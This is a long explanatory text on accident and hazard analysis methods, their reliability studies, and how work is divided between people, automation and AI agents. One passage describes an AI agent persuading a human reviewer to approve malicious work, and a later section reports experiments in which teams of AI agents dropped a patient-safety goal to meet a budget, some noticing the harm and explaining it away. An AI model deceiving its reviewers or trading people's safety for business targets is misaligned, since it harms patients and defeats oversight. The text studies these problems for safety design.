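Engineers wrote the process model for an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brake controller registers a landing when, for instance, the wheels carry weight, so an analyst can look for conditions, such as a crosswind, that would delay that signal. A neural network that learned to recognise pedestrians from millions of images contains no such rule for an analyst to examine.

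The analyst can still write down what the network has to get right. An STPA control structure describes what each part does, not how it works inside, so "where people are and which way they are moving" is a usable entry for any driving software. Engineers can then test the behaviour from outside, as they would with the dummies.

However, Leveson and Thomas want each loss scenario to explain why the process model was wrong, because engineers cannot prevent the error without knowing its cause. If a network misses one test dummy in a thousand and nobody knows why, engineers can retrain it until it passes the test, but they cannot be sure that it will detect a person in a wheelchair.

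Dobbe recommends expecting learned models to fail and putting protections around them. In 2016, a Tesla in Williston, Florida, drove into a truck crossing the road, and investigators found that the car's automation was not designed to identify such a truck. Dobbe says the maker should either ensure that the system can detect crossing trucks or restrict it to situations where missing one is harmless. Neither remedy requires understanding the network's internal workings.

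Protections of this kind are easier to specify for a car than for a general-purpose AI agent. A car has only a few control actions, and engineers can describe most of the dangerous situations by distance and speed. An agent that writes code and sends messages can do harm in far more ways. Leveson and Thomas maintain that their four kinds of unsafe action are complete, but the analyst still has to identify the situations in which an action is unsafe, and no list of those is complete. STPA is therefore likely to be most useful where everything an agent does must pass through a few control points, such as an internet connection or a human reviewer.

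An agent might also deceive its human reviewers. In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent persuades a reviewer to approve malicious work. Leveson and Thomas's security guidance has the analyst consider how an adversary could falsify feedback, and an analyst can treat the AI itself as the adversary. This covers more than breaking links in a network, because it includes false messages as well as missing ones. The analysis does not measure how persuasive the agent is.

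A stricter answer is to avoid using AI where a mistake would be intolerable. *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* calls AI an "unassurable" technology and would ban it from the command and control of nuclear weapons. A ban makes sense where older technology can do the job, but it is little help to a company whose product is the AI.

### Keeping the analysis up to date

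A control diagram shows who is supposed to control what at the time it is drawn. A diagram of Uber's test programme from early 2017 would have shown two people in each car and would have been out of date by the end of the year. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson writes that accidents often happen because a change has broken the assumptions behind the original hazard analysis. She wants engineers to record these assumptions and the reason for each decision in the design documents, where the next person to change the design will see them. She also wants them to update the analysis whenever the system or its surroundings change, or when someone reuses a part elsewhere.

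To detect unannounced changes, Leveson and Thomas add assumption-based leading indicators, which are warning signs that an assumption is weakening or no longer holds. Leveson worked on the certification of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Its designers assumed that air traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, over the following 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that figure, so somebody has to keep monitoring traffic density.

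For the company testing automated cars, a few of the indicators might look like this:

| Assumption | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Operators watch the road | Video shows them looking away more often than last month | Shorten shifts or add a second operator |
| People cross where the software expects them | Operators report people crossing elsewhere | Avoid those streets until the software can cope |
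| The car can slow down by 7 metres per second squared | Brake tests give a lower figure | Lower the speed limit |
| The software behaves as it did on the test track | Engineers retrain it | Repeat the track tests before using it on the road |

The last row matters most for learned software, which companies may retrain often. Retraining usually does not change the hazards or the control structure, so the analyst does not have to start again. But earlier evidence about what the software can recognise may be out of date.

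Some assumptions are wrong from the start, such as Uber's assumption about where people cross the road. If the operators had had a list of assumptions to check, they could have reported that this one was false.

A warning sign is useless if nobody has to respond to it. Leveson describes a chemical company whose engineers judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and it contributed to explosions at two of the company's plants. The next plant's designers still assumed the catalyst was inert, and that plant also had a serious accident.

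The pressures that weaken other protections also affect the indicators. A busy supervisor may play the operators' videos at double speed and then report fewer problems. The analyst can guard against this by treating the reviews as another control loop, in which managers need feedback on how well the supervisors are watching. For example, managers could occasionally include a recording of an operator known to have used a phone and check whether the supervisor notices.

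## How reliable the methods are and which to choose

Researchers test safety methods by asking several analysts to study the same accident or system and comparing their findings. The results matter because companies and governments spend money on what analysts recommend.

### What reliability and validity mean

A method is reliable if people who apply it to the same case get the same findings. Researchers check this by comparing different analysts' findings, or by asking one analyst to repeat the work weeks later. A method is valid if its findings are correct. Nobody has a complete list of the true causes of an accident, so researchers usually compare an analyst's findings with an expert's. Two analysts can agree and both be wrong, but if they disagree about whether one decision influenced another, one of them must be wrong.

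Suppose two analysts consider the same 100 possible links between the decisions behind an accident. Each draws 20 links, and they have 10 in common.

| | Analyst B draws the link | Analyst B leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst A draws the link** | 10 | 10 |
| **Analyst A leaves it out** | 10 | 70 |

The analysts agree on 80 of the 100 possible links, but 70 of these are links that neither of them drew, and nobody would draw most possible links. The hit rate, the share of B's links that A also drew, is only 50%.

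The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four numbers. It multiplies the two agreement counts, subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. Here that gives (10 × 70 − 10 × 10) / √(20 × 20 × 80 × 80), or about 0.38. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers in this field usually want at least 0.8.

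### Tests on real accidents

Analysts had used AcciMaps for years before anyone tested them. In a 2007 doctoral thesis, *An investigation into the validity and reliability of the AcciMap approach*, Branford had several people analyse the same accident using the same guidelines. Each participant's results differed from the experts' and from every other participant's. Some differences did not affect the meaning, and a better procedure could have removed others. The rest changed the meaning and came from steps that depend on judgement, so Branford considered them arguably unavoidable.

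*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, two using AcciMap and two using STAMP, Leveson's accident model. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. An earlier conference version (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) reported 61% and 31%. The change suggests that the scores depend partly on how reviewers decide whether two differently worded causes are the same.

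The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. Filho and colleagues treat this as a measure of validity, but it does not show that either method was wrong, because an AcciMap and a control diagram may correctly describe different parts of the same accident. With so little overlap, a company's choice of method can largely determine which causes it identifies.

In the largest test, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners in Queensland, Australia, analysed the Uber crash with three methods and did so again four weeks later. They used AcciMap; CAST, which applies STAMP to an accident that has already happened; and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches contributory factors to a network of tasks. They practised each method for half an hour on the Zeebrugge ferry accident, then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions.

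The researchers gave participants the contributory factors, so nobody needed to find them in a report. With AcciMap, participants had to place 37 factors at the right levels and draw the links between them. With the other two methods, they had to match each factor to a control loop or a task, then choose a category for it from a list. The table shows the hit rates. The comparison between analysts covers only ten of the more experienced participants.

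| Method | Task | Same analyst, four weeks later (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Place factors at levels | 76% | 57% |
| AcciMap | Draw links | 36% | 27% |
| CAST | Match factors to control loops | 66% | 61% |
| CAST | Choose a category | 43% | 56% |
| AcciNet | Match factors to tasks | 54% | 49% |
| AcciNet | Choose a category | 56% | 44% |

None of the hit rates reached 80%. Analysts agreed with their own earlier work about equally well with all three methods (Matthews coefficients of 0.47 to 0.49). Different analysts agreed with each other more when using CAST (0.49) than when using AcciNet (0.34) or AcciMap (0.31).

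The low score for AcciMap's links is the most serious result, because the links are what an AcciMap adds to a plain list of causes. A similar problem appeared in a healthcare study by Igene and colleagues, in which three teams mapped the same case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links.

CAST's lead is less certain than it looks. Its users received a finished control diagram and only 17 factors, while AcciMap's users had to choose among 666 possible pairs of factors. The ten analysts also form only 45 pairs, and the comparison counts each pair twice, which makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are. But Filho and colleagues found a similar lead in complete analyses, where nobody had simplified the task, so the materials probably don't fully explain it.

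Real investigators would probably agree even less, since they also have to find the factors and draw their own control diagram. But most of the participants were new to the methods, and more training might have improved their agreement.

Agreement with experts was no better. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared practitioners' results for the same three methods with an expert analysis. They found moderate scores for all three and concluded that none was satisfactory.

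### How far practice has moved from Rasmussen's method

One reason for the disagreement is that Rasmussen and Svedung left few instructions. In *‘Remixing Rasmussen’*, Waterson, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed 26 studies that used AcciMaps between 2000 and 2015, on subjects from hospital infections to police operations. Fifteen did not explain how the analysts had built the map. The maps had between 7 and 71 causal factors, with an average of 38.

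Most of the studies kept Rasmussen's six levels, although some changed the labels to suit the subject, for instance by adding hospital management. Two borrowed logic gates or fault trees from engineering to show how causes combine. Others added a timeline or standard categories of human error. One group developed "Impromaps" for accidents in which an operator had improvised.

The bigger departure is that AcciMaps typically focus on failures, according to Waterson and colleagues, whereas Rasmussen and Svedung's generic maps covered normal work. Waterson and colleagues describe one study that combined accidents, in a map of crashes involving young drivers, but it too summarised causes and possible remedies. An analyst who looks for failures in a single accident may never examine how people work when nothing goes wrong.

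Waterson and colleagues suggest that reliability may partly be the wrong thing to worry about. They borrow an argument from the psychologist Karl Weick that a theory can be any two of general, simple and accurate, but not all three. An AcciMap is general and simple, so it may not be accurate. They value AcciMaps as a way to explore an accident and persuade people that it had more than one cause.

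This defence works well for a map that managers discuss in an interview, where they can correct a wrong link, but poorly for one that a government uses to decide which law to change.

### Pooling several analysts' work

In 2021, researchers compared three forecasting methods, Net-HARMS, STPA and EAST Broken Links, by having three groups of participants apply them on two occasions. Participants using STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no statistically significant difference between them.

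In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that people working alone with Net-HARMS did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's forecasts. Experts also judged that some of the apparent false alarms might be credible risks.

However, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false findings as well as true ones. The effect depends on the rule for combining the analyses. Suppose three analysts work independently, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a real risk and a 10% chance of including a given false one.

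| Rule for keeping a risk | Chance of keeping a real risk | Chance of keeping a false one |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst lists it | 50% | 10% |
| Any of the three lists it | 88% | 27% |
| At least two of the three list it | 50% | 3% |

The second rule suits an early forecast, when missing a risk is worse than checking one too many. The third suits a decision to spend a lot of money on a link in an AcciMap. Both work less well when the analysts share blind spots, as colleagues with the same training often do.

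### Eight methods scored by experts

To choose among methods, Stanton and colleagues instead analysed the Uber crash with eight of them, then scored each on four sets of criteria: which levels of the system it covers, how well it fits seven principles of accident causation, how sound it is as a method, and how practical it is. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Method | What the analyst produces | Ease of use | Time needed | Training needed | Evidence of reliability |
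|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Decisions and events by level | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Bow-tie | Causes and consequences on either side of one event | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| EAST Broken Links | Networks with missing information | Medium | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures that lead to one event | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| FRAM | Functions, and how variation in one affects others | Low | High | High | Not rated |
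| HFACS | Failures sorted into standard categories | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| CAST | Failures of control and feedback | Low | High | Medium | Not rated |
| STEP | A timeline for each person or machine | High | Medium | Low | Not rated |

AcciMap and CAST were the only methods to cover every level. AcciMap also fitted six of the seven principles, all but migration, which was more than any other method. It tied with fault trees for first place in soundness and came first for practicality, so Stanton and colleagues recommended it for investigating road crashes.

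Scoring on the seven principles favoured AcciMap because they come from Rasmussen's own 1997 paper, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that its good result there is unsurprising. They based the practical ratings on their own experience, and some of them had used AcciMaps for years, so a newcomer might find the method harder to use than they did. The reliability ratings are now out of date, since later tests found more agreement when analysts used CAST than when they used AcciMap.

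### A trial with British police forces

Britain had specialist bodies to investigate air, sea and rail accidents but none for roads, where about 1,700 people died each year. In 2018 the government gave the RAC Foundation, a motoring research organisation, £480,000 to find out whether there was a case for creating one, according to the Department for Transport's *Deepening our understanding of road traffic collisions*. The work became the Road Collision Investigation Project, which used AcciMaps on Stanton's advice.

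*Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) describes how three investigators working with police forces mapped 37 crashes, most of them fatal or very serious. Stanton trained them in two sessions about two months apart. When their AcciMaps were tested, the median correlations were above 0.8, both with Stanton's answers and with the investigators' own earlier ones. Longer training may partly explain these high correlations. But very few people took part, and the investigators may have remembered some answers because the second session included a refresher on the training cases.

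The 37 maps contained 1,656 factors, which Stanton sorted into 19 categories. Of these factors, 1,063 had contributed to a crash and 593 were protective, meaning they could have made a crash less likely or less harmful. Recording protective factors is a useful addition to Rasmussen's method because a government can then see what to keep as well as what to change.

A second analyst sorted the factors from five of the studies. The two analysts agreed on 90.6% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, a score that adjusts for agreement by chance. This shows that people can use the categories consistently, but not that the factors belonged on the maps.

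Some of the listed factors probably did not contribute to a crash. Almost 60% of the factors were above the two lowest levels, which Stanton takes as a reason to look beyond drivers and roads. But the investigators were told to look for contributors at every level, so they were likely to find some. The category "evidence, data and statistics" supplied 118 of the contributory factors, although a statistic cannot cause a crash. Stanton's example, a 13% rise in emergency-department cases involving alcohol and driving, may be a good reason for a campaign against drink-driving.

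Stanton also combined the links from all the maps and found that legislation and regulation had the most influence on other factors. This is weak evidence that new laws would save the most lives, because the ranking is based on the number of links, not the size of their effects. The Queensland analysts also agreed less on the links than on any other part of an AcciMap.

The project's *RCIP Feasibility Study* had a sensible warning about this. It told analysts to state what they did not know, so that readers could see which recommendations were "truly evidence-based" and which involved expert judgement. On the Tempe map, for example, an analyst could label three links as follows:

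- **Documented:** Volvo's emergency braking did not act because Uber had arranged for it to switch off.
- **Inferred:** a second person in the car would have discouraged the operator from watching television.
- **Judged:** an international standard would have led Uber to keep two people in each car.

*RCIP A new approach to road collision investigation*, a presentation on the trial's lessons, acknowledges that causal links at the higher levels are always difficult to prove and suggests combining many investigations to strengthen the case. This works if each investigator finds separate evidence, such as a cancelled safety barrier at each of several crash sites. If 37 maps all repeat the assumption that budget cuts made drivers less careful, they are no more convincing than one.

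The RAC Foundation's *Road collision investigation project final report* (2022) found a very strong case for a permanent investigation branch, and at the same time the government announced that it would set one up.

### Do the methods prevent accidents?

None of these tests, reviews or trial reports shows that organisations have fewer accidents after they adopt the methods. Stanton says evidence is still needed that the resulting safety measures work.

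Such evidence is hard to collect because major accidents are rare. Suppose companies in an industry each average one serious accident every ten years, and a method halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 90 companies that use the method and 90 that do not for five years. They would also have to assign the method at random, because companies that volunteer for it may already be more careful.

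Road crashes are common enough for a smaller study, but other changes can hide a method's effect. Stanton notes that British road deaths fell by an estimated 300 in 2020–21, probably because people travelled less during the pandemic. Researchers could allow for this by introducing the method in some police areas before others. But these methods are supposed to encourage national measures, and a new national law would affect every area at once, leaving none for comparison.

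A cheaper experiment could at least test the recommendations. Researchers could give the same accident file to teams using AcciMap, CAST or no special method. Engineers and managers who did not know which method each team had used could then judge whether each recommendation was practical and likely to work. A method that did no better than using no special method would be hard to justify, although doing better would not prove that a method saves lives.

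### Choosing a method

Researchers disagree about which accident analysis method to use. Stanton and colleagues prefer AcciMap because it is quick and easy, while *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* recommends CAST for people working alone or in small teams, because different analysts agree more when they use it. An organisation that wants to get managers and front-line staff talking has good reason to start with an AcciMap. If one analyst's findings will decide an expensive redesign, CAST is the safer choice, preferably with a second analyst working independently.

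The tests do not show which method is most reliable for a system with no accident record, so the choice depends on what the team wants to know and how much of the design exists. In the table below, the times for AcciMap, CAST and EAST Broken Links follow Stanton and colleagues' ratings, and the others are rough estimates.

| Question | Method | Data needed | Time | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
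| Whose decisions shaped this accident? | AcciMap | Accident report, interviews | Short | Easy to draw and discuss | Links that rest on opinion |
| Which controls or feedback failed in this accident? | CAST | Accident report, diagram of who controls what | Long | More agreement between analysts | Engineering categories that fit social problems badly |
| What could go wrong in each task, including managers' tasks? | Net-HARMS | List of tasks and how they connect | Long | Covers planning and supervision | More risks than anyone can deal with |
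| What if information does not arrive? | EAST Broken Links | Who tells whom what | Medium | Shows how groups depend on each other | Overlooks false messages and unplanned channels |
| What if a function fails or the system pursues the wrong measure of success? | Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes | Purposes, functions and main equipment | Short for a first sketch | Works before anyone has assigned the jobs | Does not show who has to act |
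| When would a command be dangerous, even if nothing has broken? | STPA | Control actions and feedback | Long | Leads to requirements that engineers can test | Misses situations the analyst did not imagine |

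## Dividing the work between people and machines

Once analysts have mapped the people who affect a hazard, Rasmussen and Svedung ask which part of the work each person controls. An ActorMap may show three people who could stop a dangerous job, but the job will still go ahead if each of them leaves it to the other two to stop it. Automation makes the question harder because a machine may take over work that one of the three used to do.

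### Six criteria for allocating roles

Rasmussen and Svedung list six criteria that influence who does what. The examples in the table use the invented company from earlier, whose delivery robots ask a remote operator for help at difficult roads.

| Criterion | How it divides the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norms and practice | By profession, rank or union agreement | Only mechanics may open a robot |
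| Load-sharing | So that nobody has too much to do | Each request goes to the operator with the shortest queue |
| Functional decoupling | So that people need to exchange little information, above all in fast processes | The robot dodges pedestrians itself, and the operator decides only when to cross |
| Competence | By skill | Only senior operators deal with collisions |
| Information access | By who can see what the job requires | The operator with the camera view decides whether the road is clear |
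| Safety and reliability | So that more than one person or team tests a critical function independently | The robot crosses only if its software and the operator both judge the road clear |

These criteria often conflict, and their influence changes over time. Load-sharing and safety conflict most directly, because a second check looks like wasted effort whenever the first was right.

An organisation chart may not show how people have settled these conflicts. Rasmussen and Svedung distinguish the formal organisation, which may record only who holds legal and financial responsibility, from the functional organisation, which is how people actually divide the work. They cite a study of aircraft carriers in which Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that crews followed rank in quiet periods, coordinated across ranks when the pace of flying was high, and organised themselves flexibly in emergencies.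 Each person belonged to several overlapping groups and watched what their neighbours were doing. Rasmussen and Svedung thought most businesses would consider so much overlap inefficient, and that normal commercial pressure would probably eliminate it.

### The connectivity matrix

Rasmussen and Svedung use a connectivity matrix to find the functional organisation. The analyst interviews people about who gives information to whom, then draws a grid with a row and a column for each person. A mark means the person in that row informs the person in that column. The analyst reorders the rows and columns until the marks form square blocks along the diagonal. Each block represents a group of people who work closely together.

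For the delivery-robot company, the reordered matrix might look like this:

| From ↓ to → | Operators | Shift manager | Trainer | Engineers | Testers | Safety manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operators** | – | ● | ● | | | |
| **Shift manager** | ● | – | ● | ● | | |
| **Trainer** | ● | ● | – | | | |
| **Engineers** | | | | – | ● | ● |
| **Testers** | | | | ● | – | ● |
| **Safety manager** | | | | ● | ● | – |

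The company has two groups, and the only link between them runs from the shift manager to the engineers. If the shift manager is too busy to pass on complaints, the engineers will not hear that robots are stopping too late. Nobody tells the operators when an update changes how the robots behave. The matrix also shows that operators don't report hazards to the safety manager, although the organisation chart might include that reporting line.

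A repair to a Swedish bridge shows why informal links need attention. To save on maintenance, a workshop repaired the bridge's locking mechanism on a verbal order, without a technical specification. Nobody told the inspector, who checked the bridge at regular intervals, not after repairs. An analyst who asked only whether the bridge had an inspector would have missed the problem.

### Three checks at Clapham Junction

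In December 1988, a commuter train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, and 35 people died. Technicians had been rewiring the signals, and a loose wire had stopped one signal from turning red.

The railway had planned for the technician, the technician's supervisor and an engineer to each check such work independently. According to Rasmussen and Svedung, staff shortages and tight schedules led to a more "efficient" arrangement, in which the supervisor helped with the physical work and neither the supervisor nor the engineer checked it independently. The technician was supposed to count the wires separately at the end, but had made the count part of the job itself.

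Such a change can let many more faults through. In a hypothetical example where each check misses one fault in ten and the checks are independent, three checks together miss one fault in a thousand. A single check misses a hundred times as many.

As at Zeebrugge, the loss would be hard to notice. Suppose the team does 200 jobs a year and makes a wiring mistake in one in a hundred. With three checks, a fault would get through about once in 500 years, and with one check about once in five years.

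Keeping all three people would not have been enough if they had stopped working independently. A supervisor who helped with the wiring can still inspect it, but may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a mistake. Rasmussen and Svedung want organisations to identify which divisions of work are essential for safety and audit those in particular. A signalling auditor could ask who made the last wire count and whether that person had also done the wiring.

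### Leaving people to watch the automation

Automation often removes the person who would have noticed a surprise and adapted to it. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, describe this as the loss of a layer of risk management. The remaining operator may be needed only when the software cannot cope. After an accident, that operator can become a "liability sink", blamed for software decisions they may not have understood.

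Ryan and colleagues propose writing down who is responsible for each decision, action or omission, then looking for responsibilities that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Duplication can be deliberate, as it was at Clapham Junction, but it becomes dangerous when each person assumes that the other has done the job.

The Uber operator in Tempe was paid to do a similar monitoring job, but millions of ordinary drivers now do it too. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed while the driver has to watch the road. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in its lane, killing the other driver. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stationary cars and killed both of their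 drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars' systems braked or steered before impact.

In both crashes, the driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary cars, although one of these drivers then lost control and hit a barrier. The Ford's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary car at that speed in the dark, so its driver was the only effective protection. The San Antonio driver was looking at the car's central screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone, so automation was only part of the problem there.

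Ford had added a camera to check that drivers watched the road, but a brief glance ahead reset its timer. If the timer allowed five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and glanced up for half a second would never reach the limit, despite looking away almost 90% of the time. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 134 metres each time the driver looked away. The camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same direction. The NTSB called for national performance standards for these cameras. Two crashes are too few to establish how often supervision fails, and the NTSB found that the federal data on such crashes is probably incomplete.

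A watchful driver also has to be able to correct the car. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook traffic in a simulator while automation helped to steer. On every automated drive, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without alerting the driver, who had to intervene to avoid a crash. The more the driver and the automation pulled the wheel in different directions, the less the drivers felt the car understood them. Drivers also felt less in control when the wheel resisted their corrections.

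George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, since the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. The experiment also made it easy to stay alert, because each drive lasted less than two minutes and the researchers had warned participants that the system might cause a collision. A commuter whose car has worked well for a year has much less reason to expect a failure.

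### Remote help for driverless cars

A driverless taxi can send a question to a remote assistance agent when its software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures for one of the largest fleets. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. China long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but has since relaxed the rule.

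Aurora (2026), Waymo, Tesla and other companies described their remote assistance arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's agents wait for requests rather than monitoring the cars, and the cars resolve most requests on their own before an agent answers. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to pull over safely if nobody replies. Its agents work 12-hour shifts. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, but only as a last resort.

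None of these companies refers to Rasmussen's criteria, but the arrangement is a good example of functional decoupling. The car handles anything that needs a response within a fraction of a second, and people handle questions that can wait a few seconds. Nobody has to watch the road for hours in case the software fails. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. People can also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

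But an agent can also undo a protection that was working. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car's system then prompted an agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus, whose stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the car did no worse than the drivers around it, but it would have done better without the agent.

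Waymo says that its cars can reject an agent's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt that the cars reliably reject dangerous advice. The safety criterion suggests a stricter rule, in which the car moves only if the agent and the car's software both find that the bus has no active signals. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a parked bus, and the company would face pressure to relax the rule.

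Waymo had already tried to solve the problem with a software update, which it said it completed on 17 November 2025. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). In November 2026, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a new investigation covering 2,895 cars. An update that only helps the software recognise buses would not stop an agent from giving the wrong answer.

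Markey's office also criticised Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The agent in the Austin case worked in Michigan, so that incident is not evidence against overseas staff. The office was also concerned about one-way connection delays, which averaged 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. Delays of that size matter when someone is steering a car remotely, but they probably made little difference in Austin, where the car and the bus it needed help with were both stationary.

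All seven companies in the investigation refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, which is the more serious gap. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much the cars depend on people, or whether a company has enough staff to handle a surge in requests. Load-sharing works well when requests arrive independently, but if a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights and only 5% of a 3,000-car fleet asked for help at once, 70 agents would face 150 requests.

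### Teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and send each other messages. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents with a narrow part of the job tended not to follow the rules that applied to the whole job.

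Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model. In the programming tasks, a project manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. These coding agents could not message each other.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to treat at least 95% of the patients who had it. The business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, while the budget would pay for treating only 14. The researchers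 made the goals incompatible to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis patients treated was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will work more safely in a team, or that a team that was safe on one task will be safe on another.

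### Who checks the whole program?

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent harm because others are present. They had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but explained it away or said somebody else should fix it.

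Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points. This is good evidence that these behaviours matter, but not proof that they caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap, and this result was not statistically significant.

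The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how many percentage points some of them raised the average safety score above the ordinary team's.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification from the project manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file | 26.4 | 1.5 |
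| Safety specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the specification with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy, but on the news task it closed only about two-thirds of the gap. The safety lead alone made almost no difference there. The specification seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more often. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not help either.

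Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams of AI agents that wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were clearly less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead made them more ethical than the single agent's. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller with other models. All the models came from one company, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

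Srinivasan and colleagues cite Vaughan's work on *Challenger* but do not cite Rasmussen, so any link to his criteria is an inference that their experiments did not test. On that reading, the project manager divided the work by load-sharing and functional decoupling, and gave nobody the job of testing the whole program. The result resembles Clapham Junction, but the railway had assigned its checks and then lost them under pressure of work, whereas the agents' checks were missing from the start. The experiments are therefore evidence about how to allocate roles, not about migration.

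Rasmussen and Svedung also want more than one person or team to test a critical function, which suggests a weakness in relying on a single safety lead. If the lead runs on the same model as the coding agents, it may miss the same errors they do. A developer could keep the lead as the agent that must fix problems, and have a person or a different model test the finished program separately.

The functional organisation should be easier to find in a team of agents than in a team of people, because developers can build the connectivity matrix from message logs instead of interviews. In the ordinary team, the matrix would have marks only in the project manager's row and column. But messages do not show who tested what, so a developer would also need to search the logs for the last agent that ran the complete program on real data. In many of the sepsis runs, no agent had done this.

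## Writing down the boundaries of safe operation

Dividing the work sensibly does little good if nobody can say where safe operation ends. Rasmussen wanted safety efforts to focus on "making the boundaries explicit and known". Someone must therefore state each safety limit precisely enough for others to check, and the people who could cross it must know it. How to find the limit depends on the kind of hazard.

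### Three ways to find a boundary

The larger an accident is, the less often society tolerates it. Rasmussen noticed that industries had developed a different strategy for each size of accident.

| Accidents | Examples | How people find the boundary | What they monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | Injuries at work | Statistics on past accidents | The number of injuries |
| Occasional and medium-sized | Hotel fires, train collisions, air crashes | Redesign after each accident | The defences against that kind of accident |
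| Very rare and very large | Reactor meltdowns | Predictive analysis before any accident | Whether the assumptions of the analysis still hold |

A building firm with 50 injuries a year can monitor safety with statistics, because a rise to 80 would stand out. A nuclear plant has to predict accidents instead, since even one meltdown is too many. Rasmussen and Svedung thought that fast innovation was pushing other industries toward prediction as well. A chemical company, for example, may take a new process from first idea to large-scale production before it can learn from small accidents.

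### Tight and loose coupling

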